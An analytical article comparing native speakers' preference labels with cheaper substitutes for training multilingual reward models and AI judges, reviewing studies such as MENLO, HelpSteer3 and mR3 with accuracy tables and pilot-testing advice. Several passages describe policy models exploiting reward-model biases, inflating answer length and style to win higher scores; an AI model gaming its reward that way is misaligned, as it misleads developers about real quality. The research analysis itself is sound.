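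Reinforcement training helped both models, but Qwen's gain was small, at about 51 more correct outcomes among 1,766 pairs. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 points either way for the difference between reinforcement and supervised training, but none for the difference between trained and untrained judges. If the uncertainty is similar, Qwen's true gain could be between 0.4 and 5.4 points, and Llama's between about 4 and 9. Training Qwen on MENLO's English labels alone produced no such gain.

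Even the best judge was wrong on 37% of pairs, yet Whitehouse and colleagues describe a trained Llama judge as on par with human annotators. One trained version does have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 with the human labels, higher than the 0.84 among the annotators themselves. But an untrained Qwen also reached 0.84, so alpha is weak evidence that a judge matches humans. It would be more informative to measure how often one annotator picks the same outcome as the others. The best judge's 63% would be close to a human rate of 65% but far below a rate of 85%.

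The trained Qwen did slightly better than GPT-4.1, which had the highest score among the untrained judges (59.2%). This result is useful for a developer who wants a small, cheap judge, but it doesn't show whether the stronger models released since then would benefit from the same labels.

### Better on style, no better on local facts

The gains differ by the quality that the annotators graded. The figures for Llama are for the version with both kinds of training, and the published percentages imply the numbers of test pairs:

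| Quality | Test pairs | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 499 | 55.9% | 61.9% | 54.0% | 66.5% |
| Tone | 446 | 66.8% | 67.7% | 68.2% | 71.1% |
| Localised tone | 453 | 60.5% | 67.5% | 61.4% | 65.1% |
| Localised factuality | 368 | 42.9% | 38.9% | 38.6% | 36.7% |

Both judges improved most on fluency and localised tone, the qualities developers most need native speakers to judge. They improved less on general tone, which they already judged fairly well, perhaps because warm or preachy answers have much in common across languages.

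On local facts, both judges got slightly worse at picking the outcome. Qwen's drop was only 15 pairs and may be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. When the researchers trained Qwen on the factuality grades alone, it scored 42.1%, no better than before training.

This makes sense because a grade doesn't include the facts behind it. In the Hebrew example about reaching a Tel Aviv hotel, nothing in the grades of 2 and 3 indicates that the recommended station is far from the beach. Even if the judge inferred this, the fact wouldn't help it assess an answer about buses in Kathmandu. A few thousand grades can change how a judge weighs things it already detects, but they can't teach it the geography of every city. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving the judge search tools. Labels might help more if annotators also wrote down the correct fact and where they found it.

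### About 38 test pairs per language

After reinforcement training, Qwen got the outcome right on 82% of the Turkish pairs and 38% of the Bangladeshi Bengali pairs. These percentages imply that each language variety has only 29 to 39 test pairs, averaging about 38, so Turkish had 32 correct outcomes out of 39 and Bengali had 11 out of 29. The 95% confidence intervals are about 67% to 91% for Turkish and 23% to 56% for Bengali.

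These intervals don't overlap, so Qwen is probably better at judging the Turkish pairs than the Bengali ones. Training explains little of this difference, because Qwen already got 28 of the Turkish pairs and 12 of the Bengali pairs right before training. The Bengali pairs may also be harder, for example because more of them are ties or near-ties.

The seemingly large changes in individual languages amount to only a few pairs. Accuracy fell by 15 points in European Spanish, which is six fewer correct pairs, and rose by 18 points in Romanian, which is seven more. Accuracy rose in 30 varieties, fell in 13 and stayed the same in four.

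Chance alone could produce this spread. The published confidence interval comparing the reinforcement-trained judge with the supervised one implies that exactly one of the two was right on about 29% of pairs. If the same holds for Qwen before and after reinforcement training, chance would give the changes in individual languages a standard deviation of about 9 points. The actual standard deviation is about 7. The results are therefore consistent with training having helped every language by the same 3 points.

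Whitehouse and colleagues compare the fall in European Spanish with a rise of 2.6 points in Mexican Spanish, and take this as a sign that their data captures differences between varieties. The Mexican rise amounts to a single test pair. The data may well capture such differences, but showing this would take several hundred test pairs for each variety.

In Egyptian Arabic written in Latin letters, Llama4-Scout's accuracy rose from 28% to 94% after supervised training, a change too large to be chance, and stayed there after reinforcement training. That is about 20 more correct pairs, nearly a quarter of the total gain for the version with both kinds of training. Qwen barely improved on the same pairs. The labels in this variety may follow a simple pattern, such as the same two grades for most pairs, and Llama may have learned that pattern without getting better at judging Arabic. It would be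 worth checking how the grades are distributed before trusting the result.

### HelpSteer3's two reward models

Wang and colleagues trained scalar reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on different parts of HelpSteer3. They trained one on the 32,413 English comparisons (general, science and code) and another on only the 8,063 multilingual ones. They then tested both on two English benchmarks. RM-Bench checks whether a reward model scores a correct answer above one with a deliberate error, and JudgeBench checks whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones in general knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding.

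| Test | English labels | Multilingual labels |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 92.1% | 86.5% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 85.7% | 85.4% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| JudgeBench | 73.7% | 69.4% |

On RM-Bench, a pair is "easy" if the correct answer is longer or has more headings, bold text and lists, and "hard" if the wrong answer has these advantages. The model trained with multilingual labels therefore did better overall because it chose wrong answers for their length or formatting less often.

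The largest effect of native labels was to reduce the reward model's bias toward longer answers. When both answers were short, the English-label and multilingual-label models each scored the correct one higher in about 85% of pairs. When the researchers replaced the short wrong answer with a longer wrong one, accuracy fell by 24.8 points, to 59.8%, for the English-label model, but by only 6.4 points, to 78.3%, for the multilingual-label model.

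This difference matches the training labels. Preferred answers were on average 3.6% longer than rejected ones in the multilingual part and 9% to 19% longer in the English parts, so a reward model could do fairly well on the English labels by favouring longer answers.

The English labels gave the higher JudgeBench score, but the percentages imply a test of 350 pairs, so the gap is only about 15 pairs. A scalar model trained on every part of HelpSteer3 scored 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, lower on both tests than the models trained on only the English or only the multilingual labels. Combining the labels worked better for generative reward models. Adding the multilingual labels to the English ones left their RM-Bench score almost unchanged and raised their JudgeBench score from 73.4% to 75.1%.

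### What native speakers can't take credit for

The multilingual labels came from a different vendor, there are only a quarter as many of them, and their prompts are older than the general and science prompts. These differences make it hard to tell whether fluent speakers of Korean or French gave better labels than the English annotators.

HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, has 9,125 comparisons in English, about as many as the multilingual part, and its prompts came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. A reward model trained on those labels scored 64.5% on the hard RM-Bench pairs, compared with 80.0% for the one trained on multilingual labels. Fewer labels and older prompts are therefore not enough to keep a reward model from favoring longer responses.

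The instructions may partly explain why the multilingual labels are less biased towards length. Wang and colleagues told annotators to mark the shorter answer as slightly better when they considered two answers tied. The multilingual labels cluster around the middle of the scale, so annotators probably applied this rule more often there. If so, the lower bias comes from a tie-breaking rule and a vendor whose annotators made milder judgements, and a program could get the same benefit with English labels.

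Neither test involves anything that only a native speaker would notice. Knowing when a Korean sentence is too informal doesn't help anyone find an error in an English answer about geometry. Wang and colleagues report no test in any of the 13 languages, even though the multilingual labels are meant to improve models in those languages.

Anugraha and colleagues did test two HelpSteer3 judges in other languages. These are generative models, one labelled English and the other multilingual:

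| Test | Languages | English judge | Multilingual judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | English | 88.7% | 89.6% |
| m-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench | 23 | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| MM-Eval | 18 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| IndoPref | Indonesian | 69.6% | 68.4% |

The multilingual judge scored less than a point higher on three tests, and its advantage was no larger in 23 languages than in English. It did worse on IndoPref, which isn't very surprising because HelpSteer3 has so few Indonesian comparisons. Anugraha and colleagues list 40,500 training examples for the multilingual judge, the size of the whole dataset, so it may have learned mostly from English labels, with multilingual labels making up a fifth.

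### Human labels in a larger mixture

The judge mR3 covers more languages than HelpSteer3 or MENLO, but human preferences are only part of its training data. Anugraha and colleagues combined HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena votes with exam questions, mathematics, programming tasks and safety examples. The final training set has 100,000 examples in 72 languages.

The researchers also filtered the human-labeled examples. A larger AI model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each example three times: with instructions and reasoning in English, with instructions in the example's own language and reasoning in English, and with both in the example's own language. The researchers kept an example only if all three verdicts matched the existing label. They then dropped examples that a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, solved in all five attempts.

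The first step removes every case in which a native speaker disagreed with GPT-OSS-120B. Some of those labels were surely mistakes, but others may have come from Thai or Polish speakers who noticed something the model had missed, and these are the labels most likely to correct an AI judge. The remaining data contains human choices that a strong AI model could already reproduce, along with that model's reasoning for the new judge to imitate.

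The judges still improved with training. The smallest version of mR3, built on Qwen3-4B, rose from 68.8% to 72.2% on IndoPref and from 80.1% to 82.6% on MM-Eval. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, rose from 73.2% to 74.1% and from 84.3% to 86.1%. Their teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 72.2% on IndoPref, which the smallest version matched after training and the largest had already exceeded before it.

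Anugraha and colleagues credit the gains to multilingual training data. As evidence, they cite R3, their earlier English-only judge, which did worse on the multilingual tests. The smallest R3 scored 70.8% on IndoPref. But the R3 models were trained on 4,000 or 14,000 examples, so the amount of data changed as well as the languages. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the human preferences from that of the translated exam questions. That would require retraining mR3 without the arena votes and HelpSteer3, then measuring how much accuracy it loses on native speakers' choices.

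Community Alignment would be a good dataset for such an experiment because it has far more human choices outside English than HelpSteer3. Zhang and colleagues' training test, which compared ways of sampling answers, doesn't serve this purpose because an AI judge picked the winners.

Anugraha and colleagues also asked 20 native speakers to rate the judges' written reasoning from 1 to 3. When mR3 reasoned in the speaker's language, it averaged 2.78 for factual accuracy, compared with 2.06 for the untrained Qwen model. Several annotators preferred reasoning in their own language to reasoning in English. But the judges' verdicts were most accurate when the instructions and reasoning were in English. A team that wants native speakers to check a judge's reasoning may therefore have to accept slightly less accurate verdicts.

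### Native raters and AI judges on the same answers

A judge that picks more winners correctly may still be a poor reward, because the policy model can learn to exploit its remaining mistakes. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore tested their trained Qwen judge by using it to train a policy model, which also started as Qwen3-4B. They used 3,000 MENLO prompts, excluding those about local facts because the judge was bad at evaluating them.

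Three other AI judges graded the new model's and the original model's answers to 1,398 test prompts in all 47 varieties. Each judge graded the new model higher, by 0.78 points out of 5 for the trained Llama judge, 0.85 for Qwen3-32B and 1.16 for GPT-4.1.

Native speakers then graded answers in ten varieties: Modern Standard Arabic, Brazilian Portuguese, French, German, Tagalog, Thai, US English, Vietnamese, and Hindi in both scripts. The trained Llama judge's results for the same varieties allow a direct comparison:

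| | Native raters | Trained Llama judge |
|---|---|---|
| New model better | 55.7% | 69.7% |
| Original model better | 35.2% | 9.6% |
| Tie | 9.1% | 20.7% |
| Average grade, original model | 3.31 | 3.36 |
| Average grade, new model | 3.67 | 4.22 |
| Gain | 0.36 | 0.86 |

The native raters confirm that the new model is better on average. With about 290 test prompts across the ten varieties, a 20-point lead is very unlikely to be chance. But the raters preferred the original model's answer more than a third of the time, while the AI judge preferred it less than a tenth of the time. A developer who relied on the AI judge would expect almost no users to notice a change for the worse.

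People and the Llama judge gave the original model nearly the same average grade, but their average grades for the new model differed by more than half a point. The judge therefore overrates the kind of answer that the policy model learned to write for a similar judge, rather than all answers. Both judges learned from the same human labels, so they may share some mistakes.

Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that AI judges reward a "stylistic caricature" of native quality. Suppose that in the training pairs, Brazilian answers with a local expression usually beat answers without one. A judge could learn either that one well-placed expression helps or that more are always better, since both rules fit the labels if few answers in the data overuse local expressions. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy model towards whatever the judge scores highest. Under the second rule, the judge would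 give a 5 to an answer crammed with slang that a reader in São Paulo would find embarrassing.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The new answers might instead be longer, more neatly formatted or more emotional, and the AI judge might overvalue any of these qualities. To help decide between the explanations, researchers could ask the native raters why they preferred the original answers and count local expressions in the answers on which people and the judge disagreed.

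Some evidence suggests that training on human labels makes a judge less likely to overstate gains. Of the three judges, the trained Llama judge gave the smallest gain across all 47 varieties, and the untrained GPT-4.1 gave the largest. But the judges also differ in other ways, and native speakers graded only ten varieties, all with plenty of training text, so the gains in languages such as Nepali and Gujarati remain unchecked.

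The experiment also doesn't show what the labels contributed. Whitehouse and colleagues compared the new policy model with the original one, but not with a policy model that had the untrained Qwen judge as its reward. That judge gets the outcome right almost as often, so it might have produced much of the same improvement.

### Small preferences can grow in training

HelpSteer3 includes measurements of a policy model exaggerating what its reward model scores highly. Wang and colleagues trained copies of the same Llama model with their different reward models, then tested them on three sets of English prompts. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the win rate rose from 62.4% to 87.0% with the English-label reward model, but only to 69.8% with the multilingual-label one. The models ranked in the same order on MT Bench and WildBench.

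The English-label policy model's average answer on Arena Hard also more than tripled in length, from 3,020 characters to 10,203. Annotators had preferred English answers that were 9% to 19% longer, and training amplified this preference. Asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text, the model explained the notation, wrote and explained the tune, recommended software and gave tips on composing. The multilingual-label model wrote a tune and a short note.

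Wang and colleagues defend the long answers by arguing that readers can skip what they don't need. Beginners may appreciate an explanation of ABC notation, but someone who reads slowly or pays for mobile data by the megabyte may not want one.

The multilingual labels overemphasized headings. Preferred answers had 3.6 times as many as rejected ones, and the policy model used about twice as many on Arena Hard as before, though its answers stayed about the same length.

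The policy model trained with multilingual labels may have scored lower for reasons other than the quality of its rewards. All three tests are in English, and AI judges' bias towards long answers may have favoured the English-label model. Length doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because a third policy model, whose reward model was trained on NVIDIA's earlier English data, reached 80.7% on Arena Hard with answers only 18% longer than the original model's. The policy models also trained on different prompts, in the languages of their reward models' labels. The English-label model trained on about 27,500 prompts and the multilingual-label model on about 5,800, so the multilingual-label model had less training overall and hardly any in English.

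Anugraha and colleagues ran a fairer test, with prompts in several languages. They trained a Qwen model by direct preference optimization, using either mR3 or the multilingual HelpSteer3 judge to choose the better answers. Across 23 languages, the original model beat GPT-4.1-mini's answers 39.1% of the time. This rose to 45.2% with mR3 and 47.0% with the HelpSteer3 judge, even though mR3 had been more accurate on all four tests of judging. But GPT-4.1-mini was also the judge that compared its answers with the Qwen models' answers. In MENLO, native raters measured less than half the gain that an AI judge did, so native speakers may also see smaller improvements here.

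## Choosing between native labels and cheaper substitutes

Native labels improved MENLO's judges by only a few points, so a developer may ask whether something cheaper would work as well. Developers could use software to translate the many existing English labels, have AI judges produce new ones, or extract preferences from translators' corrections, which were made for other purposes.

### The case for English labels

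Multilingual models learn dozens of languages before anyone trains them to judge answers. A reward model trained on English preference pairs to penalise faulty arithmetic may therefore penalise it in Korean too. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the extent of this transfer in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*.

They took 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets and made machine-translated copies in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate scalar reward model on each version, then tested the models on translations of RewardBench, an English benchmark of nearly 3,000 answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The table compares English labels with labels translated into the language of the test:

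| Test language | Llama 3B, translated | Llama 3B, English | Qwen 3B, translated | Qwen 3B, English | Qwen 7B, translated | Qwen 7B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 69.6% | 70.7% |

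The smaller models trained on English labels scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. Among the models with seven billion parameters, the lead shrank to about a point and reversed in Spanish. At that size, the reward model trained on translated Spanish labels had the highest score of all five in Spanish, Italian and Chinese.

Hong and colleagues argue that English training works well because it changes the model's internal representations least. Training data damaged in translation could also explain part of the result. The largest gain was in Chinese reasoning, where the Llama model scored 52.6% with translated labels and 79.3% with English ones. Those tests include a lot of code, which translation software can easily corrupt.

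The average over the four categories hides that English labels did worse than translated Chinese labels on Chinese chat questions. On those questions, the larger Qwen model scored 55.0% with English labels, barely better than chance, and 67.9% with translated Chinese labels.

None of these reward models was trained on native speakers' labels. Each translated pair keeps the preference label from its English original, and another reward model had labelled 60,000 of the roughly 108,000 English pairs from which the researchers drew their training data. The experiment therefore compares two cheap substitutes for native labels. It also covers only languages with plenty of training text, so it can't show whether English labels would work for Nepali or Yoruba.

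### What a translated benchmark can measure

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) used Google Translate to extend the same benchmark to 23 languages. People checked the translations, and the researchers removed prompts with several translation errors or with concepts specific to English. The remaining pairs kept their preference labels from the English version.

Because the content is the same in every language, a lower score outside English suggests that the model judges less well in that language or that the translation harmed the pair. AI judges scored about 3% lower on average than in English, and scalar reward models scored more than 8% lower. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the test, scored between 81.9% in Persian and 85.2% in French. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual preference training, reports that two newer models beat the benchmark's original baselines.

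M-RewardBench is a good test of whether a judge can still recognise a wrong or unsafe answer in another language. Half of its general pairs test reasoning, where a correct answer is usually correct everywhere. But it can't test much of what native speakers notice. The filter removed many prompts that depend on a particular place, and the same software translated both answers in every pair. If one English answer sounds natural and the other stiff, both may come out equally stiff in Czech.

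A small part of the benchmark comes closer. It uses human translators' scores for several translations of the same text between English and either German or Chinese. For English to German, GPT-4o picked the better translation in 95 of 100 pairs when the scores were far apart and in 61 when they were close. For English to Chinese, the figures were 98 and 80.

A high score on translated pairs can therefore give a developer too much confidence. In tests by Anugraha and colleagues, an untrained Qwen3-4B judge scored 88.0% on the English benchmark and 84.5% on its translations into 23 languages, including Indonesian. On IndoPref, where native speakers chose between answers originally in Indonesian, it scored 68.8%. Part of this gap comes from differences in taste, since no judge can match people who disagree with each other. Still, a developer who saw only the translated benchmark would think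 the judge was almost as good in Indonesian as in English.

### English labels on local prompts

MENLO offers a test with local prompts. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B judge on only the English grades and tested it on all 47 language varieties. The table shows how often each version got the outcome right:

| Quality | Untrained | English labels only | Labels from all varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
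| Fluency | 55.9% | 55.3% | 61.9% |
| Tone | 66.8% | 68.8% | 67.7% |
| Localised tone | 60.5% | 57.4% | 67.5% |
| Localised factuality | 42.9% | 41.9% | 38.9% |
| All four | 57.1% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

The judge trained on English labels did worse than the untrained one by 12 pairs out of 1,766, which could easily be chance. The ten-point gap between the two trained judges on localised tone is much too large to be chance. English labels seem to have helped only with general tone, which depends less on place.

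After English-only training, the judge got 74 of the 148 English pairs right, up from 68. In the other 43 varieties, its number of correct answers fell from 941 to 923 out of 1,618. Training on every variety left the English score at 68. These changes are small, but they suggest that labels help most in the language they come from.

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that English-only training isn't enough, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of language from the effect of having less data. English accounts for four of the 47 varieties, so the English-only judge had about 400 training pairs, while the multilingual judge had more than ten times as many. A judge trained on 400 pairs in Thai and Gujarati might have done just as badly. A fair test would compare a judge trained on 400 English pairs with one trained on 400 pairs spread across all the varieties.

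The two studies made different comparisons, so their results are compatible. Hong and colleagues found that English labels worked better than machine translations of the same labels. Whitehouse and colleagues found that a few hundred English labels produced no overall improvement in a judge that could already compare answers. A scalar reward model can't score anything sensibly before training, so it has much more to learn from English labels.

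The tests also require different knowledge. An error in a proof is still an error after translation, so English pairs can teach a reward model to detect it. But a Korean verb ending that is too familiar for an elderly customer has no direct English equivalent, so a judge has little chance to learn about it from English pairs.

### Labels from an AI judge

A developer can avoid translated answers by translating only the prompts. The policy model then writes several answers in the target language, and a reward model or AI judge picks the best one.

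Hong and colleagues used their English-trained reward model to pick the best and worst of four answers that Qwen2.5-7B wrote to each of 10,000 prompts. They then trained Qwen on these pairs with direct preference optimization. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers rose, and the largest gain was 9.3 points, in Spanish. Reward models trained on translated labels did no better than the English-trained one in any of the four languages.

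GPT-4o decided who won these comparisons, so native speakers might see a smaller improvement, as they did in MENLO.

Whether AI labels are good enough depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. If its mistakes are random, the developer can make up for them by collecting more labels, which cost very little. Consistent mistakes are different. Suppose that when two Hindi answers differ only in naturalness, the judge picks the stiff one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the reward model will learn to score the stiff answer higher by

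ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

and a million more labels from the same judge will only make it more certain of that figure. Native speakers make consistent mistakes too, but they are less likely to share this one.

### Corrections of machine translations

When a translator corrects a machine translation, the original and corrected versions form a preference pair, with the corrected version as the winner. In *CAPO*, Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 such pairs, 100 from English into each of Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

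In one German example, the software left the English word "Turncoat" in the sentence, and the human editor replaced it with *Verräter* ("traitor"). Another example has the same German sentence on both sides, presumably because the editor found nothing to fix. That pair contains no preference, so a developer who reuses corrections should remove unchanged sentences first.

GPT-4 Turbo then graded the models' answers to 80 general prompts in each of seven languages, on a scale from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 7.03. Direct preference optimization on the corrections raised the average only to 7.09, while Pokharel and colleagues' own training method raised it to 7.40.

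Their method adds a term to the training loss that divides the log-probability of the corrected translation by that of the raw one. They intend this to give clear preferences more weight, but the published formula seems to do the reverse. Log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio is largest, and lowers the loss most, when the model gives the raw translation the higher probability. This makes it hard to explain why the method did better.

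It is also unclear what the model learned from the corrections. Its German score fell from 7.43 to 7.07, although German was in the training data. Its scores rose by 0.33 to 0.39 in French, Spanish and Japanese, which were not in the training data. If the corrections had mainly taught natural phrasing in each language, German should have gained more than French. Pokharel and colleagues didn't compare the corrections with native preference labels, and no native speakers judged the final answers.

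Corrections are a better fit for training translation models. *Tower+* (2025), which presents a family of such models, reuses professional linguists' corrections of an earlier version's output, along with their choices between competing translations. For general conversation, a reward model chooses the preferred answers instead. Corrections can teach a model to avoid mistranslated words, but they contain little information about whether an answer is helpful or suits the person who asked. They are also cheap only for a company that has already paid the translators.

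### How closely AI judges match native speakers

The largest comparison is now mainly of historical interest. For PARIKSHA, Watts and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, judge the same answers as native speakers of ten Indian languages. The table gives Fleiss' kappa:

| Task | Between people | Between GPT-4 and the combined human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | 0.54 | 0.49 |
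| Comparing answers to cultural prompts | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Grading one answer | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Grading answers to cultural prompts | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 came close to people on comparisons, but the table slightly overstates how close, because a combined verdict is easier to match than one person's. GPT-4 also picked a winner too often when both answers contained invented facts, doing so in 87% of those pairs, compared with 53% for people.

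GPT-4 was better at ranking models than at judging individual pairs of responses. On average, the rankings from GPT-4's comparisons and from people's had a Kendall's tau of 0.76, so they put about 88% of model pairs in the same order. For grading in Bengali, tau was 0.43, or about 72%. GPT-4 also ranked itself 1.4 places higher on average than people did. A developer could have used it to find the best of several models in most of these languages, but its grades would have made poor training labels.

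Newer judges do better in the few languages where researchers have checked. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's judgments with those of one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on about 100 pairs per language. Cohen's kappa was 0.66 in English, 0.63 in Korean and 0.65 in Chinese. When neither the judge nor the native speaker called a tie, they chose the same winner 88% to 93% of the time.

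With only 100 pairs, each kappa could be off by more than 0.1, so a modest weakness in Korean might not show. The prompts were also translated from English. The researchers were studying how safety training affects helpfulness, so in some pairs one answer refused a harmless request and the other complied. Choosing between those answers is much easier than choosing between two polite Korean letters.

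*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) includes a language with far less training text. Two native speakers per language and Gemini 3.5 Flash marked phrases in which a chatbot contradicted or agreed with a user's false claim:

| Language | Kappa between two people | Kappa between people and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.75 |
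| Yoruba | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The gap between the two columns grows from 0.04 in English to 0.22 in Yoruba. The gap may be overstated in the four languages other than English, because their annotators started from the same draft labels, which probably made them agree more. Marking phrases is also a different task from choosing the better answer. But the order of the languages would fit with Gemini reading Yoruba less well than English.

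*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a study of translation, found a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings correlated with native speakers' ratings at above 0.86 in French and Indonesian, but at 0.73 or a little more in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian.

None of this settles the choice between native labels and substitutes for a particular product. A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on what it judges. In MENLO, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, got the outcome right without further training on 69% of pairs for tone, 66% for localised tone and only 38% for local facts.

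### Testing a judge before buying labels

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of this research, recommends checking a judge on a representative sample in the target language and reporting how well it agrees with people. A developer can use a similar check to decide whether to pay for a full labelling program.

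Suppose three native speakers compare 200 pairs of answers, and an existing AI judge picks the majority's winner in 140 of them. Its accuracy is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.064

or about 6 points either way. With 100 pairs the margin would be 9 points, and with 400 it would be 4.5. If only 50 of the pairs concern local customs, the margin for those is about 13 points, so the pilot should include plenty of whatever the developer is most worried about. The prompts should come from real users or native writers, and models should answer them directly in the target language.

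A developer can't interpret a judge's accuracy of 70% without knowing how often people agree with each other. Suppose three annotators are unanimous on 125 pairs and split two to one on another 75. Two annotators picked at random will agree 75% of the time. If the judge matches the majority on 100 of the unanimous pairs and 40 of the split ones, its accuracy is 70%, and it agrees with a randomly picked annotator about 69% of the time.

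The judge is therefore probably worse than another native speaker would be. The estimated gap is about 6 points, but the true gap could be anything from under 1 point to 11. If the same pattern held across 400 pairs, the range would narrow to between 2 and 10 points. At five minutes per label, labeling those pairs would take 100 hours and cost $750 to $3,000 in wages at the advertised Hindi rates.

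The 25 pairs on which the judge contradicted all three annotators are worth reading one by one with a native speaker. If the judge missed incorrect bus routes and closing times, a search tool would help it more than labels. If its mistakes have nothing in common, the developer may be able to use it anyway and average them out over many AI labels. If it keeps choosing stiff or overfamiliar answers, more AI labels will repeat the fault, and native labels are the most promising remedy.

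Even then, the developer should first try changing how the judge works. In MENLO, showing Qwen3-4B both answers at once, instead of one at a time, raised its accuracy from 41% to 57%, a far larger gain than training on native labels produced. The 57% includes 3 points from adding a grading guide to the paired version. A newer model may also close the gap.

The developer should try these changes on half of the pilot pairs and keep the other half for a final check. Someone who tries ten equally good judges on 200 pairs and keeps the one that scores highest may overestimate its accuracy by up to 5 points by luck.

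A full program is justified if the best available judge still does clearly worse than a native speaker on the unseen half, and most of its mistakes are about language or tone. It isn't justified if the judge agrees with annotators about as often as they agree with each other, including on local prompts. If the annotators themselves rarely agree, the developer should find out why before buying anything.

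The pilot can reveal a large weakness, but not whether labels will fix it. A gain as small as Qwen's 3 points on MENLO would take more than 1,200 test pairs to distinguish from chance, if training again changed whether the judge was right on about 29% of pairs. With 400, only gains above about 5 points would be detectable. It is therefore safer to buy labels in stages, perhaps a thousand pairs at a time, and to stop if the trained judge isn't improving.

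A developer who chooses a substitute still needs native speakers to check the trained policy model, because AI judges may overrate its answers. If they compared the old and new models on 200 prompts, the margin of error would be about 13 points, which is small enough to detect a lead as large as the 20 points that native raters gave MENLO's new model.
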